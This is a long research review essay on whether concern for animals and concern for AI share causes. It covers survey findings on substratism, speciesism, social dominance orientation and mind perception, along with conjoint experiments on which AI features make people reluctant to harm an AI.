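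The groups are not sharply separated. A factor analysis gives every answer a loading on every group, which measures how strongly the answer goes with that group when the others are held fixed. Pauketat and Anthis counted an answer as part of a group if its loading was .35 or more. Chimpanzees had a loading of .57 on the humans' group and .26 on the robots' group, and chickens had loadings of .49 and .28. The five humans all had loadings of zero or slightly below on the robots' group. Robots only just qualified for that group, with a loading of .35, and had a slightly higher loading (.37) on the group of questions about AI rights and fairness. Animals therefore lie between humans and robots, though nearer to humans. One plausible reading is that people have a little general willingness to include unfamiliar kinds of being, which would affect their answers about apple trees and robots most,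 animals somewhat and neighbours not at all.

The chimpanzee and the chicken had loadings of only .09 and .02 on the group of questions about AI rights and fairness, so caring about these animals had almost no connection of its own with wanting AI to have rights. The groups of questions could still correlate with each other, so a weak link through general moral concern remains possible.

Pauketat and Anthis also sorted the respondents themselves into three clusters. The 63 people in the most favourable cluster saw more mind in AI, felt more positively towards it, supported its rights more and had wider moral circles than the 110 in the least favourable one. A middle cluster contained the remaining 110. This pattern is weak evidence of a general disposition to care, because the moral circle scores were among the measures used to form the clusters. Nearly all the other measures were about AI,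 so a weak correlation between wider moral circles and concern for AI is enough to produce the pattern.

### Diet and donations

Avoiding meat is often a sign of concern for animals, and unlike questionnaire answers, it isn't affected by a person's tendency to agree with every statement. If concern for animals and concern for AI go together, people who restrict animal products should on average care more about AI.

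Pauketat and Anthis found no such difference. People with restricted diets scored 0.18 points lower than other respondents on the seven-point measure of exclusion, after adjusting for age, politics and other demographic differences. They also attributed about 5 points more mind to future AI on a scale from 0 to 100, but neither difference was statistically significant.

This is weaker evidence against a link than it may seem. The 95 per cent confidence interval for exclusion ran from 0.69 points lower to 0.32 points higher, so the data are compatible with a fairly large effect of diet. Judging by the coefficients, only about one respondent in six, or roughly 45 people, had a restricted diet. The researchers also grouped all such restrictions together, although some people give up meat for health or religious reasons. Diet did not even predict the width of the moral circle, a measure that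 included two animals. Because the diet measure had trouble detecting concern for animals, it cannot be expected to show much about what correlates with that concern.

Diet did predict one outcome, the amount respondents donated. Each respondent received a two-dollar bonus and could keep it or give any part of it to one of five organisations. Respondents gave 29 cents on average, and having a restricted diet was the strongest predictor of how much they gave. Pauketat and Anthis had included donations as a sign of willingness to act for AI, and three of the organisations, among them the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Future of Life Institute, work on the risks of future technology. But most of the money went to Mercy For Animals and the World Wildlife Fund, so the result mainly shows that people who avoid animal products give more to help animals.

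The two researchers nevertheless saw weak evidence of a link in these donations. People who gave more were slightly less likely to exclude AI from justice (r = -.15) and slightly more likely to support protective policies (r = .13) and to value future AIs' feelings (r = .12). Because most of the money went to animals, the researchers suggested that moral consideration may generalise from animals to AI or the other way round. These correlations are small, each accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation or less. Donations had no significant correlation with willingness to campaign for AI rights, which one would expect to be the outcome most similar to giving money. General generosity could explain the correlations that did appear, since a generous person may give money to help chickens and also agree more readily that robots deserve protection.

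### Levels of concern in the AIMS survey

Pauketat and colleagues first ran the AIMS survey in November and December 2021. Unlike a sample of fairly young, liberal Prolific users, it can show what Americans in general think. The polling company Ipsos recruited the 1,232 respondents to resemble the adult population in age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income, and the researchers then weighted the answers to correct remaining differences. Percentages for the whole sample have a margin of error of about 3 points, which accounts for the precision lost through weighting.

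Concern for sentient AI was higher than the researchers had predicted. Pauketat and colleagues report that 75 per cent of those with an opinion agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, and 82 per cent that they deserve protection from people who enjoy inflicting pain. Agreement was lower on proposals that would raise AI's status or place demands on people. About 59 per cent supported welfare standards for sentient AI, 48 per cent wanted to include it in the moral circle and 37 per cent wanted to give it legal rights. Eighty per cent thought AIs should be subservient to humans.

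These percentages exclude the roughly one in six people who chose "No opinion", so only around 40 per cent of all respondents agreed to include sentient AI in the moral circle. Respondents rated the AIs that existed at the time an average of 34 out of 100 for having feelings and 63 for thinking analytically.

Respondents also tended to show more concern for the kinds of AI they saw as closely connected to humans. Exact digital copies of human brains, for example, scored 3.33 on average, while video game characters scored 2.46. But the kind of AI accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Most of the rest came from differences between respondents or from people answering inconsistently.

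Concern for animals might extend to AIs that resemble them. When Pauketat and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023, animal-like companion robots received about as much concern as human-like robots that work in shops, so looking like an animal may help. Exact digital copies of animals scored about the same as both kinds of robot, but they also did not differ significantly from AI personal assistants. This last result is more surprising, because a perfect copy of a dog's brain would presumably have the dog's feelings, and people who care about dogs for their feelings have no obvious reason to care equally about a personal assistant. Respondents may care much less about an animal once it is software, as substratism would predict, or they may have taken "exact digital copies of animals" to mean something like realistic animations.

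The second survey took place in April and May 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, with 1,169 new respondents. Nine of 93 comparisons with 2021 showed a significant change. People felt more threatened by AI, saw more mind in it and thought sentient AI was more likely to exist within a century. Concern for animal-like companion robots rose significantly. Concern for several other kinds of AI also rose, but not significantly, and support for the rights and respectful treatment of sentient AI fell slightly. Pauketat (2026) describes moral concern for AI as significantly higher in 2023 than in 2021 in *2025 End of Year Summary*. Concern for particular machines and support for the rights of sentient AI in general may therefore have moved in different directions.

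Pauketat and colleagues think that growing fear of AI could reduce support for its rights. They compare this possible outcome to the situation of farmed animals, which people acknowledge are sentient but do not legally protect. The 2021 survey found little evidence of such a trade-off among individuals. People who were cautious about creating sentient AI, such as those who wanted to ban it, were no more or less concerned than others about how humans treat it.

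The Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024* compared a sample from Ipsos with one from Prolific and found significant differences on 82 per cent of the questions. The Prolific respondents showed less moral concern for AI and saw fewer risks from it. The averages from the earlier Prolific survey are therefore a poor guide to the general public, although a sample with unusual averages can still give roughly correct correlations. Pauketat reports that the institute ran another wave and a supplement in 2025, and that its current projects include research on substratism.

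### Concern for animals and for AI in the same people

After the questions about AI, respondents to the AIMS survey answered a matching pair of questions about animals and another about the environment. Each pair had one question on the moral circle and one on the importance of welfare. Pauketat and colleagues averaged the answers to each pair into a measure of moral consideration.

People gave animals and the environment far more consideration than sentient AI. In 2021, the subject of a question (AI, animals or the environment) accounted for 24 per cent of the variation in answers about the moral circle. Pauketat and colleagues reported 25 per cent in 2023, so the gap had barely changed after two years of news about AI.

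Attitudes toward animals and AI are linked if people who give animals more consideration than others do also give AI more. The gap between the average scores doesn't show whether this is so. If everyone gave AI exactly two points less than they gave animals, the averages would differ by two points, but the correlation would be perfect. In the 2021 survey, Pauketat and colleagues found positive correlations between consideration for animals and the measures of moral consideration for AI. They describe this as a possible "spillover" of moral consideration from one kind of being to another.

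The correlation could also come partly from the survey's design or from how people answer surveys. Two of the six questions measuring concern for the treatment of sentient AI had the same wording as the two about animals, which may have inflated the correlation. The researchers did not define "moral circle" for respondents, and anyone who did not understand the phrase may have given the same vague answer each time. Respondents also answered dozens of questions about AIs before the ones about animals, and may have tried to keep their answers consistent. Pauketat and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that people tended to agree with the statements or wanted to look moral.

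People who showed more concern for the environment also tended to show more concern for AI. The environment as a whole has no feelings, so this correlation can't come from a belief that every sentient being matters. It may come from a general willingness to give moral standing to nonhuman things, or from general support for good causes. Either would be a shared basis for these concerns, but would have little to do with animals in particular. The same habits of answering could also produce the correlation.

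Diet is better evidence here because it is not a reaction to the wording of a statement. Pauketat and colleagues found that vegans showed more moral consideration for AI than other respondents, in regressions that controlled for age, gender, politics, religion and other demographics. In their summary, they list a vegan diet and frequent exposure to stories and news about AI as especially predictive of moral consideration. They argue that the finding about vegans supports the idea of a spillover, since veganism usually involves a sense of obligation to animals but not necessarily to machines.

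A vegan could reach the same position without concern for animals causing concern for AI. Someone who stopped eating eggs because they believe all suffering matters already has a principle that covers a suffering computer. Both concerns would follow from that belief about sentience, which is a different shared basis from a dislike of hierarchy or a general tendency to feel sympathy. Few people reason from principles like this when they choose their food, but vegans are probably more likely than most to do so.

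The finding seems to contradict the earlier survey, in which diet made no difference to concern for AI. The way the researchers classified diets may explain much of the discrepancy. Vegans are a much narrower group than people who restrict animal products in any way, and they are more likely to have ethical reasons. The AIMS survey also had more than four times as many respondents, and most of its questions about treatment specified that the AI was sentient. If vegans care about whatever can suffer, they should differ from meat eaters more on those questions than on questions about robots in general, since many vegans presumably think robots feel nothing. But vegans are rare, so even a sample of 1,232 contains few of them, and repeating the survey with a few hundred vegans would be more useful than any of these explanations.

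Other predictors in the AIMS survey had no obvious connection with animals. Exposure to stories and information about AI predicted five of the six measures of moral consideration, but owning an AI device predicted none. Techno-animists again showed more concern, as science-fiction fans did in the Prolific survey. These results suggest that much of what makes people care about AI is specific to AI. In *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2025) used the first two waves of AIMS to study the psychology behind people's expectations of a future in which sentient AI is common.

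### Philosophers and supporters of robot rights

Philosophers are an interesting comparison with the public because many of them have thought about what gives a being moral standing. *AI rights will divide us*, an essay on how society may react to AI that seems sentient, cites a survey in which 39 per cent of philosophers considered it possible that future AI systems could be conscious and 27 per cent considered it implausible. These figures don't show whether the philosophers who think AI could be conscious also care about it, or whether they give animals more weight than other philosophers do.

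A survey on robot rights comes closer to measuring what people would care about if they accepted that a machine had feelings. In *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?*, De Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks (2022) asked 439 people from the United States, Europe and Asia about twenty possible rights, several of them adapted from a draft declaration of animal rights. Respondents were fairly willing to grant robots rights such as access to energy, updates and safety from abuse (an average of 5.02 out of 7), but less willing to grant political and social rights such as voting or owning property (3.47).

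In another part of the survey, respondents imagined that robots had a certain capacity, such as feeling pain, and rated how convincing it was as a reason to give them rights. De Graaf and colleagues then sorted respondents into three groups by their answers. The largest group, with 245 people, doubted that robots would ever have feelings but thought that feelings would be a fairly good reason for rights if they did. On average, this group rated reasons such as pain, pleasure and love 4.90 out of 7. Most of their reluctance to care about robots seems to come from a belief about robots' minds, and might disappear if that belief changed.

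A smaller group of 93 people, about a fifth of the total, rated the same reasons only 2.47 on average. They apparently denied robots rights even if robots could suffer, which is closer to substratism than doubting that machines feel anything would be. Some of them may have found the idea of a suffering robot too strange to take seriously, since they also thought it very unlikely that robots would ever have feelings. De Graaf and colleagues did not ask about animals, but asking the same question about a fish would have helped to interpret these answers. Someone who accepts a fish's pain as a reason to protect it but rejects a robot's is treating machines differently, while someone who rejects both may just think that pain is not what gives a being rights.

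## Whether bias against AI belongs to a general tendency to prejudice

If refusing rights to a robot that could suffer is a prejudice like racism, people who refuse should also tend to hold other prejudices. Speciesism correlates modestly with other prejudices, but studies of substratism have found much weaker correlations or none.

### Speciesism and prejudice against people

Caviola and colleagues gave 242 American adults the Speciesism Scale and standard questionnaires on racism, sexism and homophobia. More speciesist people scored higher on all three. The researchers also measured social dominance orientation (SDO) and several other traits, then calculated partial correlations, which show how closely two measures are related among people with the same level of a third, in this case SDO.

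| Measure | Correlation with speciesism | Among people with the same SDO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empathic concern (feeling for people in trouble) | -.46 | -.31 |
| SDO | .42 | |
| Sexism | .41 | .20 |
| Racism | .32 | .01 |
| Political conservatism | .25 | .07 |
| System justification (seeing society as fair) | .25 | .15 |
| Homophobia | .17 | .04 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | -.17 | .05 |
| Right-wing authoritarianism (respect for authority and convention) | .14 | -.08 |

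Among people with the same level of social dominance orientation (SDO), speciesism was no longer linked to racism, and its link to sexism was half as strong. Gender may explain part of the remaining link to sexism, since men averaged 3.82 on the Speciesism Scale and women 2.91, and men probably scored higher on sexism as well.

The SDO and racism questionnaires seem to overlap, so the result for racism is weaker evidence than it looks that SDO is the common source. For a correlation of .32 to fall to .01, SDO and racism must have correlated at about .75. One SDO statement is that some groups of people are simply inferior to others, which a committed racist would almost have to agree with. Controlling for SDO therefore came close to controlling for racism, so very little of the correlation could have remained.

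### The social dominance model

In *Common Ideological Roots of Speciesism and Generalized Ethnic Prejudice* (2016), Dhont, Hodson and Leite reported a test less affected by this problem. They measured ethnic prejudice mostly by asking how people felt about groups such as immigrants, Muslims and Black people. They measured speciesism with about a dozen statements about practices such as hunting, factory farming and testing cosmetics on rabbits. If SDO underlies both biases, ethnically prejudiced people should be more speciesist than less prejudiced people overall, but not more than less prejudiced people with the same SDO.

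| Sample | People | Average SDO (1 to 7) | SDO and speciesism | Ethnic prejudice and speciesism | The same, controlling for SDO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belgian students | 118 | 2.98 | .40 | .32 | .13 |
| British students and parents | 198 | 2.40 | .37 | .19 | .00 |
| White Americans online | 573 | 2.41 | .40 | .21 | .04 |
| Average, with an earlier Canadian sample | | | .43 | .24 | .05 |

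None of the correlations in the last column was statistically significant. When the researchers controlled for ethnic prejudice instead, SDO still correlated with speciesism (.28 to .35), and when they controlled for speciesism, it still correlated with ethnic prejudice (.38 to .50). SDO therefore explains the link between the two biases better than either bias explains the other's link with SDO. Right-wing authoritarianism was not associated with greater speciesism in any of the three countries after the researchers controlled for SDO.

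The surveys measured everything at the same time, so they cannot show that social dominance orientation (SDO) comes first. SDO accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation in speciesism. In a 2019 study by Lynne Jackson, people prejudiced against low-status groups were more speciesist even after she controlled for SDO.

### Prejudice and human supremacy in 46 countries

Most of this research relied on students or paid online participants in a few countries. *Prejudice Across Species Lines* (Jaeger, 2024) used a 2008 survey of 56,759 people in 46 European countries. Respondents chose which of fifteen groups they would not want as neighbours, and said how far they agreed that humans were meant to rule over nature. Those who did not want a neighbour of another race had 28 per cent higher odds of agreeing more strongly, and 22 per cent higher odds after adjusting for sex, age, education,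 income, religion and politics. By a standard conversion, the unadjusted difference is only about 0.13 standard deviations.

People who rejected marginalised groups, such as immigrants, Jews or people with AIDS, were more likely to believe in human supremacy. Jaeger found no such link for a combined set of groups that are not usually marginalised, including large families, heavy drinkers and political extremists, although rejecting Christians in particular was linked to the belief. So belief in human supremacy does not simply reflect a dislike of everyone.

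A single statement about nature is a crude measure of attitudes to animals, since a Christian might agree with it while thinking of stewardship. Jaeger therefore also analysed a survey that asked 1,566 Dutch adults eleven questions about meat, covering behaviour as well as opinions. People with more prejudice against immigrants ate meat more often and felt less shame about how farms produce it. All the correlations were in the expected direction but small, between .08 and .22, and eight of the eleven remained significant after adjusting for demographics. Jaeger suggests that the two kinds of prejudice share some causes but also have separate ones. Neither survey measured SDO, so they support a link between the prejudices but do not test whether SDO explains it.

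If substratism correlated only weakly with racism, it would differ less from speciesism than it might seem, because the link between speciesism and prejudice against humans is far from strong, and in some samples it is weak.

### A new substratism scale

In 2026 Ladak, Pauketat, Anthis, Loughnan and Wilks asked the same question about AI in *Substratism*, which reports five preregistered studies with 2,129 people in total. They defined the bias slightly more broadly than earlier work had, to cover a being's body as well as the material its mind runs on. In the first study they cut a large pool of statements to eight. A single underlying attitude best explained people's answers, and two further samples confirmed this.

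Scores on the new scale correlated weakly or not at all with other prejudices and their underlying causes. The researchers concluded that substratism has some psychological explanations of its own. The abstract gives no separate figure for speciesism, so this result does not show how closely speciesism and substratism correlate.

Substratism did correlate with how threatening people find AI and how much they interact with it, both of which are specific to AI. The result for threat is compatible with the 2022 survey by Pauketat and Anthis, in which seeing AI as a threat did not predict excluding it from justice. Their regression added threat and substratism at the same step, so the coefficient for threat left out any effect that works through substratism. If fear of losing a job makes people think less of AI, and thinking less of AI makes them exclude it, that analysis could have found no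 effect of threat.

The last two studies in *Substratism* tested whether scores on the scale predict what people do. The scores predicted who would put humans and animals ahead of AIs in moral dilemmas and charitable donations, and who would choose to learn about an AI rights charity and its petition.

The choices involving animals are the most useful for comparing substratism with speciesism. Someone who believed only that humans are superior to everything else would have no reason to save a pig before an AI. Since higher scorers were more likely to favour animals over AIs, the scale seems to measure something other than a high opinion of humans. It could still reflect a preference for hierarchy if people with that preference rank humans first, animals second and machines last. Some higher scorers may also have favoured the pig because they were sure it could suffer and doubted the AI could.

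Sabine, in the science newsletter issue *Substratism, Societal Collapse, & The Origin of Continents*, describes a study that directly addresses this doubt. Participants imagined a perfect digital copy of a person or a pig, which thought, remembered and felt pleasure and pain just as the original did. When forced to choose, they preferred to save one biological human over roughly 1,000 digital ones, and they made the same choice for pigs.

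Speciesism cannot explain the choice between pigs, because the animals on both sides are pigs and differ only in what they are made of. A person who thought pigs and humans equally important could still favour the biological pig. But the figure of 1,000 may overstate how much less people value a mind just because of its material. If the digital pigs were all copies of one animal, someone might count them as one individual stored many times, or assume that a lost copy could be restored. Others may not have believed that the copies felt anything, whatever the instructions said.

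### How much of a link SDO could produce

Pauketat and Anthis expected SDO to correlate with substratism about as strongly as it does with speciesism. They found a correlation of only .16, whereas Caviola and colleagues found one of .42 between SDO and speciesism. The difference is too large to attribute to chance in samples of this size. Questionnaire wording doesn't explain it either, because the substratism statements were adapted from the speciesism ones. SDO was also a weak predictor of excluding AI from justice, with a coefficient of .03.

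These figures make it possible to estimate how large a link between speciesism and substratism SDO could create. Take people who score one standard deviation above average on speciesism. On average, they are .42 standard deviations above average on SDO. People that far above average on SDO are in turn expected to be .16 × .42, or about .07, standard deviations above average on substratism. If SDO is the only thing connecting the two biases, there is nothing to add, and the correlation between them should be

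r between speciesism and substratism = r between SDO and speciesism × r between SDO and substratism = .42 × .16 = .07.

By the same calculation, SDO could account for most of the link between speciesism and ethnic prejudice. In the pooled results of Dhont and colleagues, SDO correlated at .43 with speciesism and .46 with ethnic prejudice. The product is .20, and the observed correlation between speciesism and ethnic prejudice was .24.

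If the correlation were .07, the two biases would share less than half of one per cent of their variation, and a study would need about 1,700 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the link. Random error in the SDO scores makes the .07 slightly too low, but correcting for it gives only about .08. The correlation of .16 is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from .04 to .27. Using .27 instead of .16 would raise the .07 only to .11.

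Social dominance orientation (SDO) alone could not produce a strong link between speciesism and substratism, even if it mattered as much for AI as for animals. If SDO correlated with both at .42, it would produce a correlation of only .18 between them (.42 × .42). To produce a correlation of .40, it would have to correlate with each at about .63, well above anything in these studies. So if researchers find a correlation of .40, most of it must come from other shared causes or from the similar wording of the questionnaires.

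### Whether the sample hid a stronger link

Pauketat and Anthis point out that their respondents were low in social dominance orientation (SDO), averaging 2.26 on a scale from 1 to 7. In a sample where nearly everyone dislikes hierarchy, SDO may vary too little to predict anything.

This explains very little of the result. The white Americans Dhont and colleagues surveyed had almost the same average, 2.41, and SDO correlated with speciesism at .40 in that group. That correlation already accounts for measurement error, so the fairest comparison is with the corrected correlation for substratism, about .19.

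The spread of scores limits a correlation, not their average. The standard deviation of SDO was 1.27 in the 2022 survey and 1.41 in the American sample. Under the usual correction for a narrow range, a standard deviation of 1.41 would have raised SDO's correlation with substratism in the 2022 survey from .16 to about .18. Raising it to .42 would require a standard deviation of about 3.6, but the largest possible on a scale from 1 to 7 is 3.

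The correction assumes that SDO has the same relationship with bias against AI at every level of SDO. Perhaps SDO leads people to look down on AI only if they strongly favour hierarchy, and an online sample of liberals contains hardly any such people. Researchers could test this by recruiting them for a survey.

A more serious difficulty is that substratism scores may partly measure doubts about whether machines feel. Such doubts may be unrelated to a preference for hierarchy, in which case they would weaken the correlation with SDO. Suppose that a substratism score combines a moral attitude with an unrelated factual doubt, and that SDO correlates with the moral part at .42. The overall correlation would be .16 if the moral part made up about 15 per cent of the variation in scores, and .30 if it made up half. Fifteen per cent seems too low for a questionnaire that asks directly whether artificial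 beings count for less, so factual doubt probably explains only part of the gap between .16 and .42.

### Whether people see AI as a social group

SDO is a preference about groups, and in 2022 most people may not have thought of AI as a group. Someone who wants immigrants to have lower status has no similar wish about software they see as a tool. Pauketat and Anthis deliberately asked about AI as a new social group, but respondents who dealt with robots or AI a few times a year may have been thinking of products. On this view, SDO will start to predict substratism once AI has a social position that people can defend or attack.

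The 2026 results are some evidence against this. *Substratism* describes AIs as already serving as virtual coworkers and personal companions, yet it found that substratism had little to do with the causes of other prejudices. But people can use AIs every day without regarding them as rivals for status, so the prediction could still come true.

It is also unclear what kind of group AI would be. According to Dhont and colleagues, people high in social dominance orientation (SDO) are especially prejudiced against low-status groups and groups that compete with their own. People high in authoritarianism are more hostile to groups that threaten shared values, such as feminists. Animals have low status and cannot organise, strike or take people's jobs, so people who feel threatened on animal issues see vegetarians as the threat instead. AI has low status because it has no legal standing, but people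 may see it as a strong competitor.

American research that Jaeger cites found three somewhat distinct types of prejudice: against marginalised groups, against unconventional groups such as atheists, and against privileged groups such as politicians and the rich. Someone who associates AI with large technology companies might resent it as they resent the rich. That resentment would have little connection with racism or speciesism and might even be stronger in people who dislike hierarchy. If some respondents look down on AI as a servant and others resent it as a weapon of the powerful, their responses could cancel out and leave a correlation near zero. Researchers could test this by asking people how much power and status they think AI has, and checking whether SDO predicts substratism only among those who see AI as inferior.

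Dhont and colleagues also raise the possibility that people high in SDO may want to keep the status of animals low in order to keep certain humans low, rather than because they care about ruling animals as such. Racists have long degraded people by comparing them to animals, and the insult loses its force if animals have a high status. The researchers cite a study in which SDO predicted support for a new mine only when high-status groups stood to benefit from it. If attitudes to animals work like this, there is less reason to expect SDO to affect attitudes to AI, because giving rights to a chatbot would do little to raise the status of refugees. An experiment could describe AI rights either as helping a low-status human group or as having no effect on human groups, and test whether SDO predicts people's views of AI rights only in the first case.

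### Shared causes other than SDO

Speciesism and substratism could still have a common source that has little to do with hierarchy. Each shared cause adds the product of its correlations with the two biases to the correlation expected between them. Suppose empathic concern, which correlated with speciesism at -.46, correlated with substratism at -.20 (an invented figure). It would add .09 to the .07 from SDO, for a total of about .16. The true total would be somewhat lower, because people high in SDO tend to have less empathy and the two contributions overlap.

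Empathy is a good candidate in the case of animals. It was the strongest correlate of speciesism that Caviola and colleagues measured, and much of the correlation remained after they controlled for SDO. But psychologists also count low empathy among the roots of prejudice in general, and substratism had little or no connection with such roots in the 2026 studies. One possible reason is that people empathize with a being only if they think it has feelings, so even empathetic people would not feel for a machine they think has none.

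Belief in human supremacy is another candidate. In *Longitudinal effects of human supremacy beliefs and vegetarianism threat on moral exclusion*, Leite, Dhont and Hodson (2018) followed 219 Americans for 16 months and found that this belief predicted the later exclusion of all kinds of animals from moral concern. Because the study measured the belief first, it is better evidence about causes than a single survey would be. Seeing vegetarianism as a threat predicted the exclusion only of animals that people eat, such as pigs, and, unexpectedly, of appealing wild ones, such as dolphins. A belief that humans outrank everything else should also reduce moral concern for AI. But the study covered only animals, and someone can believe that God gave humans dominion over animals without having any view about AI.

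Differences between men and women can test whether the two biases share causes. If whatever makes women less speciesist also affects bias against AI, women should be less biased against AI too. The difference in speciesism was large, at 0.91 points on a seven-point scale. On the exclusion of AI from justice, Pauketat and Anthis found women and non-binary people 0.08 points higher than men, with a confidence interval from 0.34 points lower to 0.50 points higher. Even if they were 0.34 points lower, the difference would be much smaller than the one in speciesism. This suggests that one of the main influences on speciesism has little effect on attitudes to AI, although exclusion from justice is not identical to substratism.

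Politics seems more likely to be a shared influence. Conservatives were more speciesist (r = .25) and somewhat more inclined to exclude AI from justice (β = .17), although the second result narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. In Dhont and colleagues' American sample, conservatism was correlated with speciesism even after controlling for SDO and authoritarianism. The researchers suggest that people may simply be reacting to animal rights as a left-wing cause. If AI rights came to be seen the same way, many people would take their position on both issues from their party, and speciesism and substratism would become more closely correlated without any deeper psychological connection.

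## Seeing minds in animals and in machines

A readiness to see minds in other beings is a more obvious shared cause of concern for animals and for AI than ideology is. Most people think it is worse to hurt something that feels than something that doesn't. People who see feelings in almost everything should therefore care more about both pigs and robots than people who see feelings only in humans.

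Seeing minds in animals and machines can link attitudes toward the two only if people feel more concern for animals and machines they think have feelings, and if people who see feelings in animals also tend to see them in machines. Researchers have good evidence for the first condition but much less evidence about the second.

### Experience and agency

The division of mental capacities into experience and agency comes from a 2007 survey by the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner. They described 13 characters, including a baby, a robot and God, and asked people how capable each was of things like feeling afraid. Ratings for hunger, fear, pain and pleasure (experience) tended to rise and fall together, as did ratings for planning, memory, thought and self-control (agency). According to *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, people put the robot's agency between that of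 a young chimpanzee and that of a five-year-old child, but gave it about as much experience as a dead person.

People hardly separate agency from experience when they think about animals. Because students' ratings of animals on these two dimensions correlated at .90, Hankins, Jenkins and colleagues (2024) added the two ratings together in *Diet Predicts Mind and Moral Concern*. Their animals ranged from frogspawn to chimpanzees, and such a wide range makes a high correlation more likely.

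In the factor analysis by Pauketat and Anthis, questions about AI's thinking and questions about its emotions formed different groups. Answers about thinking went together whether the question was about present or future AI, whereas answers about emotions split into one group for the present and another for the future. Many people apparently have one view of whether machines think, but separate views of whether present and future machines feel. A person who sees a lot of mind in animals might therefore see a lot in machines too, but only as agency, which has less to do with moral concern.

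### Twenty-six entities compared

*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* makes the broadest comparison of AIs with other things. In it, 975 Americans rated 14 AIs and 12 other entities, including two humans (an adult and a toddler), five animals, a river, a corporation and a rock. Each participant saw a random half of the 26, each with a picture and a two-sentence description, and answered every question on a scale from 0 to 100.

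Two questions measured experience by asking how far the entity could feel physical or emotional pain and pleasure. Two more measured agency by asking about self-control and about planning and working towards goals. Participants also said how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how much moral concern it deserved. The researchers averaged these two answers into a score for moral patiency, the capacity to be treated rightly or wrongly.

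| Measure | Lowest of all | Lowest AI | Highest AI | Highest of all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agency | Rock, 4 | Jennie, 22 | Cicero, 39 | Adult human, 94 |
| Experience | Plate, 4 | Roomba, 5 | Jennie, 17 | Adult human, 97 |
| Moral patiency | Rock, 12 | Roomba, 18 | Jennie, 36 | Adult human, 95 |

The AIs that participants rated included ChatGPT, the robot companion puppy Jennie, the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and Cicero, a program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy. Participants rated Cicero about as high as a chicken on agency. But they rated every AI far below an ant on experience, and their ratings of ChatGPT's experience did not differ significantly from those of a rock. People thus see machines as differing from animals much more in feeling than in thinking. Every AI also scored below the ant on moral patiency.

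These low ratings may not last. The participants judged each AI from a picture and two sentences. The paper cites an experiment in which people saw more agency and experience in ChatGPT after reading its answers to three short prompts.

Participants tended to attribute more moral patiency to AIs that they rated higher on experience. When a participant gave two AIs the same agency rating but rated one 10 points higher on experience, that one tended to get 4.3 points more moral patiency. Ten extra points of agency went with only 2.0 more. In an analysis of all 26 entities, 10 extra points of experience went with 5.2 more points of moral patiency for AIs and 4.3 more for the other entities. The link between perceived feeling and moral concern therefore seems to hold at least as well for AIs as for the other entities.

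Experience and agency together accounted for just 18 per cent of the variation in the AIs' moral patiency, so people also consider other things. The river scored very low on experience but much higher than any AI on moral patiency, perhaps because people thought of the fish or the town downstream. Among the AIs, a Tesla self-driving car and Spot, a four-legged industrial robot, scored higher than ChatGPT on moral patiency but not on experience. Both have bodies, as do Jennie and the humanoid robot Sophia, the two highest-scoring AIs. The Tesla and Spot are also expensive, and someone who says it is wrong to harm a Tesla may be thinking of its owner. The researchers ran an additional analysis and considered this unlikely to explain their findings, but they did not ask about owners directly.

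### Which features make people reluctant to harm an AI

People may feel protective towards a robot puppy and then credit it with feelings, so ratings alone cannot show whether the concern or the belief came first. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) reports a conjoint experiment that changed the features of imaginary AIs and measured the effect on moral concern. Market researchers use this method to find out how much each feature of a product contributes to people's choices.

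Each of the 1,163 American participants made 13 choices. In each, they read descriptions of two artificial beings side by side and chose which one it would be more morally wrong to harm. The descriptions listed seven of eleven features, and the computer set the level of each at random. For example, one being might cooperate with humans "to a great extent" and have no body, while the other cooperated "somewhat" and looked human.

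Because the levels were random, beings that expressed emotions did not differ on average in other ways from beings that did not. The effect of a feature is therefore the difference between how often participants chose beings with it and how often they chose beings without it. Expressing emotions had an effect of .221. Since participants chose half of all the beings, they chose about 61 per cent of those that expressed emotions to a great extent and 39 per cent of those that expressed none.

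| Feature of the AI | Effect on being chosen as more wrong to harm |
| --- | --- |
| Acts on moral judgments | .237 |
| Expresses emotions | .221 |
| Recognises emotions | .184 |
| Cooperates with humans | .176 |
| Has a human-like body | .159 |
| Tries to avoid damage | .122 |
| Communicates in human language | .113 |
| Acts autonomously | .106 |
| Runs a complex program | .091 |
| Has a robot-like body | .066 |

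The effects of the two kinds of body are relative to having no body, and the other effects compare "to a great extent" with "not at all". The remaining two features were intelligence, which had only two levels and an effect of .084, and the AI's purpose. Participants chose AIs made for companionship 8 to 12 percentage points more often than AIs made for entertainment, business or scientific experiments.

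Acting on moral judgments had the largest effect, though its lead over expressing emotions was not significant, and avoiding damage had a much smaller effect than cooperating with humans. If only perceived feeling counted, expressing emotions and avoiding damage should have had the largest effects. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see AI as a threat and grant it moral consideration on condition that it shows good intentions towards them.

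That is plausible, but the experiment may understate the importance of feeling. The researchers deliberately described the AI's behaviour rather than its inner states, because some people think machines cannot feel. An AI that "expresses emotions" might not feel them, and a participant who assumed it didn't would have no more reason to spare it than any other machine. The effect might have been larger if the description had said that the AI really felt its emotions.

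The effect of a human-like body also has more than one possible explanation. Participants may have taken the body as a sign of a mind, although the descriptions often included more direct signs, such as expressing emotions. Ladak and colleagues think it more likely that people simply favour what looks like them. When the researchers asked 20 new participants to explain their choices, almost half mentioned features that made the AI seem more human.

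The experiment shows which AI people would rather harm, but not how much they care about either. Participants had to choose one of the two even if they thought harming an AI was no worse than damaging an ordinary object.

Some of the same features affect concern for animals. Hankins and colleagues review research which found that people give animals more moral standing if the animals seem to have richer minds, and less if they seem harmful. People also feel more empathy for animals closely related to humans, such as orangutans, than for distant relatives such as frogs. Moral judgment is not one of the shared features, because people don't expect it of animals.

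### The same features or the same people

Both studies help explain why people care more about some beings than others, but not why one person cares more than another. A link between speciesism and moral concern for AI depends on those differences between people. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a framework for research on robots, separates the two questions by distinguishing measures of a robot's design from measures of a person's lasting tendency to see human qualities in things.

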